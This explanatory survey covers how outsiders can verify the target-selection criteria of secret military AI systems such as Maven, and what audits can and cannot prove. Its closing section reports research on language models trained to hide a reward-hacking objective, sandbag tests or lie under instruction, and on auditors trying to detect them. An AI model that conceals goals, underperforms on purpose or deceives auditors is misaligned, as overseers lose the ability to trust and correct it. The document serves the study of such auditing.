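# Verifying the target-selection criteria of opaque AI systems in military and security settings

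## What has to be verified, and who tries to verify it

A selection system is software that scores or ranks people, places or objects and puts some of them forward for military or security action, such as an air strike, a wiretap, a border search or an arrest. Armed forces, intelligence services, police and border agencies use such software, and they often keep the model, its data and its results secret. Verifying a system's criteria means establishing what makes it pick one candidate over another, and whether that matches what the institution running it claims. The task is partly legal, because the law of war requires an attacker to check each target before striking it, and that check now relies partly on software.

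### How selection narrows a pool of candidates

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) interprets target selection under NATO doctrine as a series of filters that shrink a pool of candidates. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, first approves the sets of targets that may enter the process. Staff then look for entities of interest, locate and describe them, and place those that meet the standard on a candidate list. Reviewers check how accurate and current the intelligence is. At validation, they assess whether each candidate is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack, then place it on a target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list. Planners rank the validated targets and assess the expected civilian harm, and the commander approves a final prioritised list. Just before the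 attack, the crew must still confirm that what they are about to strike is the listed target. Targets found too late for this process go through a compressed version of it, which the military calls dynamic targeting.

Sari finds automated tools at every stage but no system that runs the whole sequence. Machine learning is best suited to discovery, which requires correlating more imagery and signals than people can read. Other tools match a candidate's physical or technical signature against a profile, rank targets, or corroborate a nomination. Israel's Habsora system, for example, reportedly checks that a flagged telephone number is at a given address before it generates an alert. Judging whether an intelligence source is credible has proved harder to automate. Where the software is used in the sequence affects what a reviewer can check. A lawyer who reviews the candidate list can question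 what is on it, but cannot see which candidates an earlier filter dropped or which features led to the selection of the rest.

Most of these tools are decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a person who formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. One example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over a defined area, compares radar emissions with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match. Its target selection is only partly automatic, because people choose the category of target in advance. An inspector could, in principle, read through the signature library.

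The boundary between the two types depends on a human step that can involve very little scrutiny. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, observe that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, while the same error in a decision-support system does harm only if somebody acts on it. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite conflicting evidence, can lead that person to approve it passively. In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, critics of a narrow definition have raised a similar worry, objecting that it would exclude a system if one official approved the machine's proposals without scrutiny.

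### Written criteria and criteria in effect

Suppose an army's written criterion allows it to target "members of an armed group". Software cannot apply that phrase directly, so people have to convert it into something a computer can calculate. The resulting features, weights and threshold are the criteria in effect, because they determine who is selected. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of such software into stages and shows that each can put civilians at risk. In a system that learns from examples, the meaning of the written criterion can shift at four points.

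The first thing to verify is the training labels. Analysts assemble files on people they regard as known members of a group, and developers train the model on those files. If the files include a cook, a pay clerk and a man who left the group two years ago, the model learns to classify people like them as members, which may be a broader definition than any the lawyers approved.

The features a system uses to select targets also have to be verified. Wolf separates the facts that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for the group, from proxies, which only correlate with those facts in the data. A uniform is an excellent proxy in a war between regular armies, but where fighters don't wear uniforms, designers have to combine many weak proxies. Press reports on Lavender, an Israeli system whose details remain in dispute, mentioned proxies such as changing phones and addresses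 often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. People displaced by fighting also change addresses, so that proxy could flag civilians.

The model next combines the features into a score. In one of Wolf's illustrations, a person who shows all ten of a set of weak proxies has a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the group. With nine, the probability may be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which is missing. An operator who sees only the score cannot tell which features produced it.

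The last thing to verify is the threshold, the score above which the system selects a record. Wolf imagines a strict setting at which 99 per cent of the selected people are members, but the system misses half of the group. If the group has 10,000 members, the list holds 5,000 of them and about 50 other people. Suppose a commander finds missing half unacceptable and lowers the threshold, leaving the written rule unchanged. If the list then catches 8,000 members but its precision (the share of selected records that truly belong) drops to 90 per cent, it also holds about 890 people who are not members. The group size and the second setting are invented, but the trade-off between missing members and selecting non-members is general.

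Even when a score is correct, someone must still match the name to a person or building at a particular place. In 1999, NATO aircraft struck the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building. An audit of only the scoring model would miss this kind of error.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US Department of Defense's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and the data company Palantir took over as the principal contractor. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. In 2024, Central Command, which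 runs US operations in the Middle East, fed its version of the platform from 179 data sources, including drone video, satellite imagery, radar and intercepted signals. CSIS takes that count from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project.

Maven's computer-vision models find possible targets in imagery and mark each with a yellow box. When a user selects one, a separate algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen. Large language models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI* adds, without naming a source, that the software attaches confidence scores to potential targets. Maven is therefore several selection systems, each in effect with its own criteria. CSIS maintains that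 the platform speeds up targeting without loss of rigour, but offers no error rates to support that.

The Pentagon says that humans approve strikes. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reported for CNN in May 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions". A Pentagon official placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command. Commanders take advice from judge advocates, the lawyers attached to their staffs. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. These statements assign responsibility, but they don't specify how long the approver looks at a recommendation or how much of the underlying evidence is on the screen.

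The war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, produced most of the publicly available figures on Maven's use, and they come from different sources.

Most of the strike counts come from the Pentagon. The website Vision of Humanity cites Central Command for a count of 1,000 targets on the opening day and more than 13,000 by 9 April. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after one month. These counts average roughly 340 and 430 targets a day, both within the 300 to 500 a day that CSIS estimated for the campaign once it had settled, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. In June Stanley also swore in a court declaration that Maven had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 distinct targets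 within 96 hours. He was defending a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI against an environmental lawsuit, according to *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026), so he had a reason to stress how much the software contributed.

Palantir claims that Maven's user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS applied that rate to a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 and inferred about 80,000. A Pentagon official later gave a figure above 100,000, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The technology chief of Palantir, which supplies the system, has predicted that people will remember the war as the first large combat operation that AI really drove (*The First AI-Driven War?*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

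These figures measure volume. They don't show how many candidates the software proposed, how many of those candidates people rejected, or how many strikes hit the wrong thing. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war when Al-Monitor reported on it in April. According to CNN, it was still unclear in May whether AI had played any part in the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

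### Why outsiders cannot see the criteria

Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) takes three obstacles to verification from computer science and applies them to targeting. The first is deliberate concealment, since states classify how their targeting software works. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, because most of the public could not judge the software even if a government published everything. The third is a mismatch between the model and human understanding. A large neural network reaches its output through millions of numerical operations that do not correspond to reasons a person would recognise, and even its designers cannot trace a result back to such reasons.

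The distinction is useful because each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. A security clearance deals with concealment and a hired expert deals with missing knowledge, but neither makes an unreadable model readable. A simple points table that an agency keeps in a safe is opaque only because it is concealed, and one cleared inspector could understand it in an afternoon. Military policy has meanwhile been moving away from the hardest problem, making models readable. NATO's first AI strategy listed explainability among its principles, but the revised strategy set no goals for achieving it. The US-led political declaration of 2023 calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, which cover how people built the model but not how it reaches a result.

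How far an auditor gets also depends on the type of access:

- Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
- White-box access adds the model's weights and internal computations.
- Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data, code, logs and internal test results.

An auditor may have more than one of these kinds of access. The general public usually has less access than the weakest kind provides, since it sees some of the consequences of a system's outputs but cannot submit inputs.

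### Who does the checking

The operator is the first person who could audit the system and sees each recommendation as it arrives, but seldom has the time or tools to vary the inputs and see what changes. Military lawyers review individual targets and, in many states, also review new weapons before use, in what are called Article 36 reviews. An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a ministry or agency, can ask for logs and documents. The supplier knows its model better than anyone, but may not see the classified data the customer feeds into it or learn what happened after a strike.

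Outside the executive, legislatures and courts have powers to demand answers. Some Democrats in Congress have pressed the Pentagon on whether AI was partly at fault in the school strike. The court that received Stanley's declaration learned about Maven only incidentally, in a case about gas turbines. Independent researchers rely on publicly available evidence. Shabibi (2026), for example, studied early US experiments with military AI in Somalia in *Maven's dawn* and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. Other states may also try to verify the criteria, though these are usually adversaries with a case to make. According to *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, Iran's envoy told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that the use of Maven raised questions of accountability, and argued for governance centred on the UN. As a rough rule,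 auditors have less access the more independent they are, and those with the most access answer to the institution they are checking.

### Four claims, and the duty to verify

"The system has been audited" can mean very different things, depending on which of four claims the auditor tested.

1. What the criteria are: which features, weights and threshold decide the outcome.
2. Whether the fielded system applies them, as opposed to the version that somebody documented or tested.
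3. How often it errs, measured against ground truth, the correct answer for each case.
4. Whether the criteria, and the way people use them, are lawful.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. A system may apply its documented criteria faithfully and still be unlawful, or perform well in a test and then change. Accounts of Maven differ even on which language model it used. CNN's sources said that Anthropic's language model Claude had helped flag potential targets in Iran, whereas Stanley's declaration credited a version of xAI's Grok. Both accounts may be true if the platform ran both models. The Pentagon has since ended its partnership with Anthropic, which refused to lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Test results for a workflow built on one model are weak evidence of how the same workflow would perform with the other.

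Error rates also need careful definition, because "one per cent false positives" can mean either that 1 per cent of the people selected are outside the group, or that the system selects 1 per cent of all the people outside the group. Wolf uses the term in both senses. If a system finds half of the earlier group of 10,000 in a population of one million, it wrongly lists about 50 people under the first meaning and 9,900 under the second. The difference is so large because the base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the group, is only 1 per cent.

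The central legal standard is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, that it is neither civilian nor under special protection, and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids the attack. Sari notes that states also recognise this duty as customary law, which matters for countries outside the treaty, such as the United States.

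What the law requires depends largely on the meaning of "feasible", which States understand as what is practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf concludes that a precaution is feasible when the civilian lives it saves outweigh the time, resources or targets the military loses by taking it. On this view, halving a system's errors would justify a good deal of delay if it is wrong in two selections out of ten, and less if it is wrong once in a hundred. He also argues that the duty already applies when the features and threshold are chosen, and he names measuring the false positives as the first precaution to consider. If he is right, a military that has never measured how often its software errs cannot properly work out which further precautions it is legally required to take.

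Good average performance would still not be enough. Sari stresses that the duty to verify applies to the particular person or object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the shape on the sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry. Sari disagrees with the International Committee of the Red Cross, which suggests that an operator must complete the check before launching an autonomous weapon. He argues that nobody knows at launch which vehicle the weapon will find, so the duty continues until it has found one, and by then the machine is doing part of the checking.

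## What inputs and outputs alone can prove

An auditor with black-box access gets a list of records and the system's output for each. However complicated the software is, it selects x if s(x) ≥ τ, where x is the record of a person, place or object, s is the function that turns the record into a score, and τ is the threshold. The function s includes all the features and their weights.

An auditor who sees only yes/no answers cannot determine the threshold, because doubling every score and the threshold leaves the selections unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless. A more serious one arises when two systems select the same people at current settings but rank everyone else differently. An audit of current selections would not detect the difference, which would appear only when a commander lowered the threshold.

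### How many rules fit the same answers

Suppose each record holds five yes/no features: a recent change of phone, a recent change of address, contact with a known militant, residence in a particular district, and being a man of fighting age. There are 2^5 = 32 possible records. A rule assigns "select" or "leave" to each of them, so there are 2^32 possible rules, about 4.3 billion. If the auditor submits 20 different records and gets truthful answers, 12 records remain untested, and 2^12 = 4,096 rules still fit the answers, one for each possible way of treating those 12 records.

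In this small case the auditor can finish with 12 more queries. With 30 yes/no features there are over a billion possible records, which would take about 12 days to test at a thousand queries a second. With 40 features it would take about 35 years. Many real features are numbers or text rather than yes/no answers.

Auditors get round this by assuming something about the form of the rule. If the system is a points table, which gives each feature a weight and compares the total with a threshold, only 94,572 of the 4.3 billion rules are possible. This reduction depends on the assumption, which needs its own justification. A partial set of answers can refute the assumption but will seldom confirm it.

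### Features that go together

The number of surviving rules would matter less if they all amounted to much the same thing. With proxies they don't. Suppose the written criterion is contact with a known militant, and nearly everyone who has such contact lives in one district. Four simple rules are then hard to tell apart:

| Record | Contact rule | District rule | Both required | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
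| Contact, lives in district | select | select | select | select |
| No contact, lives elsewhere | leave | leave | leave | leave |
| Contact, lives elsewhere | select | leave | leave | select |
| No contact, lives in district | leave | select | leave | select |

Only records with one feature but not the other can distinguish the rules, and the auditor needs one record of each kind to distinguish all four. If 2 per cent of real records have just one of the features, a random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of containing none of them. All 50 answers would then fit both the written criterion and a rule that selects people by where they live.

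An auditor who can submit invented records can build the missing cases. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) turns this idea into a formal test, using pairs of records that differ in only one feature. A pair is responsive if the model gives the two records different outputs, and the feature's influence is the share of all pairs that are responsive. One of the paper's examples is a home postcode that acts as a proxy for race in a model used for loan decisions.

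A single pair of records that differ only in one feature but get different outputs proves that the feature can change the outcome, but not that it does so in the field. Changing a man's district while keeping his phone masts, travel times and neighbours the same produces a record that may never occur, and a model trained on real data may respond to it erratically. Using only realistic records avoids this problem, but again leaves too few records in which district varies independently of the other features.

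The test also covers only the feature the auditor thought of. A model with no field for ethnicity passes a paired test on ethnicity automatically, even if it relies heavily on district.

Some questions about a model cannot be answered by any number of queries. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if two models that agree on every input must also agree on that property. Whether changing the district can alter the selection is testable. An auditor needs documents or witnesses to learn why the developers included the district or whose files supplied the training labels, because two models with different histories can give identical answers.

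### From error rates to wrong selections

Queries show what the system selects, but judging whether it selects correctly also requires ground truth. Three numbers then determine its precision. Let b be the base rate, h the hit rate (the share of true members that the system selects) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of non-members that it selects). In a population of N people, the system correctly selects N × b × h and wrongly selects N × (1 − b) × f. Dividing the correct selections by all selections, N cancels out:

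precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

A system might screen a population of 1,000,000, of whom 2 per cent belong to an armed group, with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Non-members | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 25,800 | 974,200 | 1,000,000 |

The system classifies 986,200 people correctly, so its owner can truthfully claim 98.6 per cent accuracy. Yet 9,800 of the 25,800 people it selects, or 38 per cent, are not members. Accuracy is a nearly useless measure here, because a program that selected nobody would score 98 per cent.

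Where members of the group are rarer, a larger share of the same software's selections are wrong. If only 0.2 per cent of the population belongs to the group, and the hit and false-alarm rates are unchanged, 86 per cent of the selections are wrong. The share of wrong selections measured in one region therefore cannot be assumed to hold in another, even if the software is identical. To reach 90 per cent precision in the original population, the system would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.18 per cent, less than a fifth of its current rate.

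Different base rates can also lead auditors to disagree about whether a system treats two groups equally. Suppose 4 per cent of people in one district and 1 per cent in another are members, and the system has the same hit and false-alarm rates as before in both. Its precision is 77 per cent in the first district and 45 per cent in the second. An auditor who compares false-alarm rates finds equal treatment, while one who compares precision finds that the people selected in the second district are far more likely to be non-members.

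*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts a similar case involving COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false-positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score implied the same risk in each. The two sides were applying different standards to the same data.

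### What a sample can establish

Nobody has ground truth for a whole population, so auditors check samples. Suppose an agency investigates 100 names drawn at random from those its system selected and finds that 90 are correct. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the precision runs from about 83 to 94 per cent. On a list of 10,000 names, that means roughly 550 to 1,750 people who should not be there. Checking 1,000 names with the same success rate makes the interval about a third as wide, from about 88 to 92 per cent.

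Rare violations need much larger samples. Suppose the rules forbid selection on grounds of religion, and the auditor wants to rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that religion lies behind 1 selection in 1,000. If it did, the chance of checking n selections and finding no violation would be 0.999^n, which falls below 5 per cent at about n = 3,000, so the auditor needs about 3,000 clean checks. Yadav and colleagues get a similar result for paired queries. To detect a feature that matters in a share ε of pairs, with a probability δ of missing it, random testing takes on the order of (1/ε) × log(1/δ) pairs, which is also about 3,000 when ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05.

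Each of those checks has to establish why the system selected someone, which is harder than establishing whether the selection was correct. A man may be a militant and still be on the list because of his religion. One well-documented case proves that the system uses a prohibited criterion, but thousands of cases in which it played no part only limit how common its use can be.

A sample drawn from the selected cases also leaves out a good deal, however large it is.

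- It contains none of the people the system missed. In the worked example, 4,000 members are among the 974,200 people not selected, so a random check of 1,000 of those people would turn up only about four.
- It applies to one threshold and contains nobody whom a lower one would add.
- It inherits the errors of whoever does the checking. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 selections are wrong, but the investigators rely on the same intelligence files that produced the training labels and wrongly confirm half of them. The measured precision is then 95 per cent instead of 90.

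The 90 per cent accuracy that press reports gave for Lavender is hard to interpret for the same reasons, without knowing whom the army sampled and what counted as correct.

Findings based on inputs and outputs can also go out of date. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that populations and behaviour change after a system goes into use, and that ground truth often arrives late or never. Both problems are likely to be severe in a war, because the people under observation adapt and a strike can destroy the evidence.

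Secrecy can also make the sample less reliable. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor only had to compare outcomes between groups, which is about as simple as auditing gets. The error in those comparisons could rise sharply when the researchers cut down or anonymised the individual records, as an organisation might before handing them over. The error could be larger in a security audit, because a security agency would probably redact more than a health insurer.

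### An owner who changes the model after the audit

Everything so far assumes that the system the auditor tested is the one in use. Some theoretical work drops that assumption. Most of it concerns a company that wants to pass a fairness audit, but the mathematics does not depend on the system's owner being a company. The usual measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the share of one group that the system selects and the share of another.

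*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) is the founding paper. In its model, the auditor knows which family of rules the system's rule belongs to, such as all linear rules, and sends the system records to classify. Random sampling estimates the gap between groups to within ε using on the order of 1/ε² queries, so estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 queries, ignoring constant factors. The owner answers truthfully but may afterwards switch to any other rule in the family that gives the same answers on the queried records.

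Random sampling can then fail badly. Yan and Zhang give an example in which the auditor queries half of one group and estimates the gap correctly. If the family is flexible enough to classify the other half in any way, the owner can still change the true gap by up to 50 percentage points.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model family can reproduce any pattern of answers, it makes no difference which records the auditor picks, because the answer for one record carries no information about any other. The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and +1, a range of 2. The range still open to the owner after the audit is 2 minus the shares of the two groups that the auditor queried, so an audit of a tenth of each group leaves a range of 1.8.

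No real model is quite that flexible, but Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can fit arbitrary answers on a sizeable set of records and stay accurate elsewhere. Large modern models can often do this. They also note that an auditor who doesn't know a model's family is in the same position as one auditing a family that can produce any answers. Outsiders examining a classified system usually won't know the family.

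Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much the owner can still widen the gap after an audit of a given size. Let N be the number of records whose answers the owner could flip to widen the gap, B the number of records the auditor can query, and s the size of the larger group. The owner can later widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s, whichever records the auditor queries, because each query protects only one record. In their experiments with real model families, the owner could widen the gap by less than the bound allows, because those families cannot fit every possible set of answers. Larger audits reduced the manipulation but did not eliminate it.

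The bound is less alarming for a security system than it looks. Suppose a system selects 2 per cent of each of two groups of 5,000 people. N is then 5,000, so an audit of 1,000 records leaves room to widen the gap by 80 percentage points. But to widen it that far, the owner would have to expand the list from 200 names to about 4,000, and somebody would notice.

It would be more worrying if the owner kept the list at 200 names but drew them all from one group. The discrimination would be complete, but the gap in selection rates would be only 4 percentage points, so an audit with a tolerance of 5 would pass the system. A ratio works better for systems that select rarely. American employment regulators, for example, expect every group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's, and here the ratio would be zero.

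An ordinary update replaces the audited model with one that nobody has tested, so the problem arises even if the owner isn't trying to deceive the auditor, as most ministries presumably aren't. Although the new model wasn't chosen to produce the worst outcome, as a hostile owner's would be, the old model's answers are still weak evidence of how the new one handles records the auditor never tried.

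### An owner who gives the auditor different answers

These theorems assume that the owner answers truthfully during the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an owner who gives the auditor different answers from those that ordinary users get. It assumes that the owner receives all the questions at once and knows they come from an auditor. It also assumes that the auditor has some idea of which answers are plausible, perhaps from a public dataset, and that at least one plausible set of answers would also count as fair. If the owner knows what the auditor regards as plausible, it can always appear both fair and honest by choosing such a set.

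There is evidence of such behaviour in practice. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements the regulators would have found. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and calculates that, in an audit of 400 queries split evenly between two groups, a model's owner can hide a gap of one percentage point between the groups by altering just two answers. More generally, a model can answer normally on every record an auditor tries and differently on others, so the auditor cannot rule out concealed behaviour from normal answers alone.

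The auditor's main defence is information that the owner doesn't know the auditor has. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a private set of records with known correct answers restores some chance of detecting deception. That chance rises the further the owner has to depart from the truth to look fair, but it can still be small. By the formula in the 2026 paper, if two answers in 400 are false and the owner recognises only one in five of the auditor's private records, the auditor has a 2 per cent chance of detecting the deception with five such records and an 18 per cent chance with fifty.

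Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues also propose hiding the auditor's questions in a much larger set of records. The owner must answer for the whole set, and a cryptographic technique lets the auditor read some of the answers without revealing which. To be reasonably sure of passing, the owner has to falsify answers across the whole set. In their experiments, this often roughly doubled the probability of detection. It helped little where the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of the records, and detection stayed very unlikely there even with fifty known answers. Many of the minorities relevant to a security audit are smaller than that.

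All of this is harder to arrange for a secret system. A bank's regulator can collect independent evidence about who repaid a loan, but an intelligence service is often the only body that claims to know who belongs to an armed group. Court acquittals or independently gathered casualty records might serve as private ground truth, but they cover a small and unrepresentative share of the people selected.

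### Simpler rules and better access

The impossibility results assume flexible models and black-box access, and auditing becomes considerably easier if either assumption is relaxed. For linear rules, Yan and Zhang note that under favourable conditions an auditor can learn the rule itself with about d × log(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of features. With ten features and ε = 0.001, that is around 70 queries, ignoring constant factors, compared with a million for random sampling. Godinot and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared four types of model on three datasets. On the two larger datasets, simple linear models left an owner very little room for manipulation, whereas the tree-based models on one of them allowed manipulation across almost the whole range. On the smallest, with 395 students, even some of the simple models were flexible enough to be hard to audit.

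Checking one property can also take far fewer queries than reconstructing a rule. Suppose an agency says that its system uses at most k of the hundreds of fields in its database. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Distribution-free Junta Testing* that, for yes/no features, an auditor can test this claim with roughly k²/ε queries, however many fields there are in total. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) reduces this to roughly k/ε. The test catches a rule only if the rule disagrees with every k-feature rule on at least a share ε of cases, so a system that used an extra field for one person in 10,000 could easily pass.

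Using fewer questions is possible only if the auditor chooses each one in light of the previous answers. Chen and colleagues show that if the list is fixed in advance, the number of questions needed grows at least as fast as 2^(k/3). For k = 60 and a tolerance of one third, that is about a million questions, compared with roughly 11,000 for the 2018 method, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An owner who insists on seeing every question beforehand can tailor its answers and also prevents the auditor from using the most efficient method.

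Getting slightly more than a yes or no from a system can help as much as having a simpler model. Yadav and colleagues consider an owner who also supplies the closest record that would have received the opposite answer. For a linear rule, the difference between the two records has the same direction as the weights, so any feature that stays the same has a weight of zero. One truthful reply therefore shows whether the feature matters, whereas random testing needed thousands of pairs. The result does not cover owners who lie. Godinot and colleagues argue from their theorem that regulators should get more than black-box access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) has since measured how much the extra access helps.

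## How much access an auditor needs, in experiments with known answers

To measure how much extra access helps an auditor, researchers build or train a model with a property they have chosen, such as a bias of known size or a hidden habit, and test whether an auditor with limited means can find it. If auditors with one kind of access succeed and auditors without it fail, the access probably made the difference. An outsider cannot run the same experiment on a working targeting system, because the outsider doesn't know which criteria it actually uses and so can't check the auditor's findings against them.

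### Trading access against data and compute

Goyal and colleagues vary the auditor's access, data and compute together. Access starts with the model's final answer, then adds the numerical score behind it, and then the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. Data is the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has. Compute is the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network that estimates the property in question from whatever the auditor can see. The researchers trained a probe 64 times for each combination in a grid. Combinations that give equally good audits form a curve, which shows, for example, how many additional queries would make up for a missing hidden layer. Their contour plots use the best of the 64 runs, which slightly overstates how well an auditor would do, since a real one would not know which run was best.

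The first task was to estimate the demographic parity gap. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, pushing some towards a wide gap between two groups and others towards a narrow one. The probe then estimated each gap using between 4 and 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it. An inspector checking whether a system selects people from one district more often than another should therefore ask for more records before asking for the weights.

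This advice assumes that the outputs are genuine. In the second task, which used 1,500 classifiers, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different record, chosen to reverse the answer but look plausible. The probe had to tell these substituted responses from genuine ones.

The researchers scored the detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

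The probe stayed at about 0.50 when it had only the yes/no answers, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the numerical score raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05, for a total of roughly 0.69. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably still contains traces of the record that produced the answer, while the yes/no answer contains none. The internal values in this experiment were real but came from the wrong record. An owner who also fabricated the internal values would be harder to catch, although Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers consistently is difficult.

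The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. Access to one hidden layer added about 0.13 to the AUROC, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The approximate averages show how far data could replace access:

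| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. But the models differed greatly, which the averages don't show. With the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule about access based on one model could be badly wrong for another.

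The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as claiming not to know something when a user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie it was close to chance. More training data usually made performance on these unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the kind of lie they were trained on.

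The practical difference is larger than it appears from the two numbers. Suppose the scores of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets each detector to wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest replies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 83 per cent of the lies, and one with 0.67 catches about 4 per cent.

### Searching for an objective that someone has planted

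In all three tasks, the auditor knew what to look for and had labelled examples of it. Auditing games are harder because the auditor has to work out whether anything is wrong with the model and, if so, what.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams that had not been told the objective then investigated the model. Their methods included behavioural tests, tools for examining its internal computations, and searches of its training data. Three of the teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. That team also had no access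 to the model's weights and could only query it, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the value of the data from the value of the weights.

AI agents have had less success with the same puzzle. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13 per cent of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. The success rate rose to 42 per cent when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings.

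The UK AI Security Institute's game went worse for the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people audited five models. Three were benign and two were sandbaggers, trained to perform below their real ability on certain tests. The team spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and internal probes, and classified one model correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and flagged all three benign models, partly because harmless oddities made them look suspicious. After another 80 hours, in which the team could also retrain the models, it had two right out of five, slightly below the two and a half that coin tosses would average.

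Retraining on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the benign models too, so it was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

Five models and one team are too few to estimate a success rate. *AuditBench* uses 56 language models, made by giving each of 14 hidden behaviours to four models that were trained differently. The behaviours include constant flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent does the auditing, which allows 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt, the agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right.

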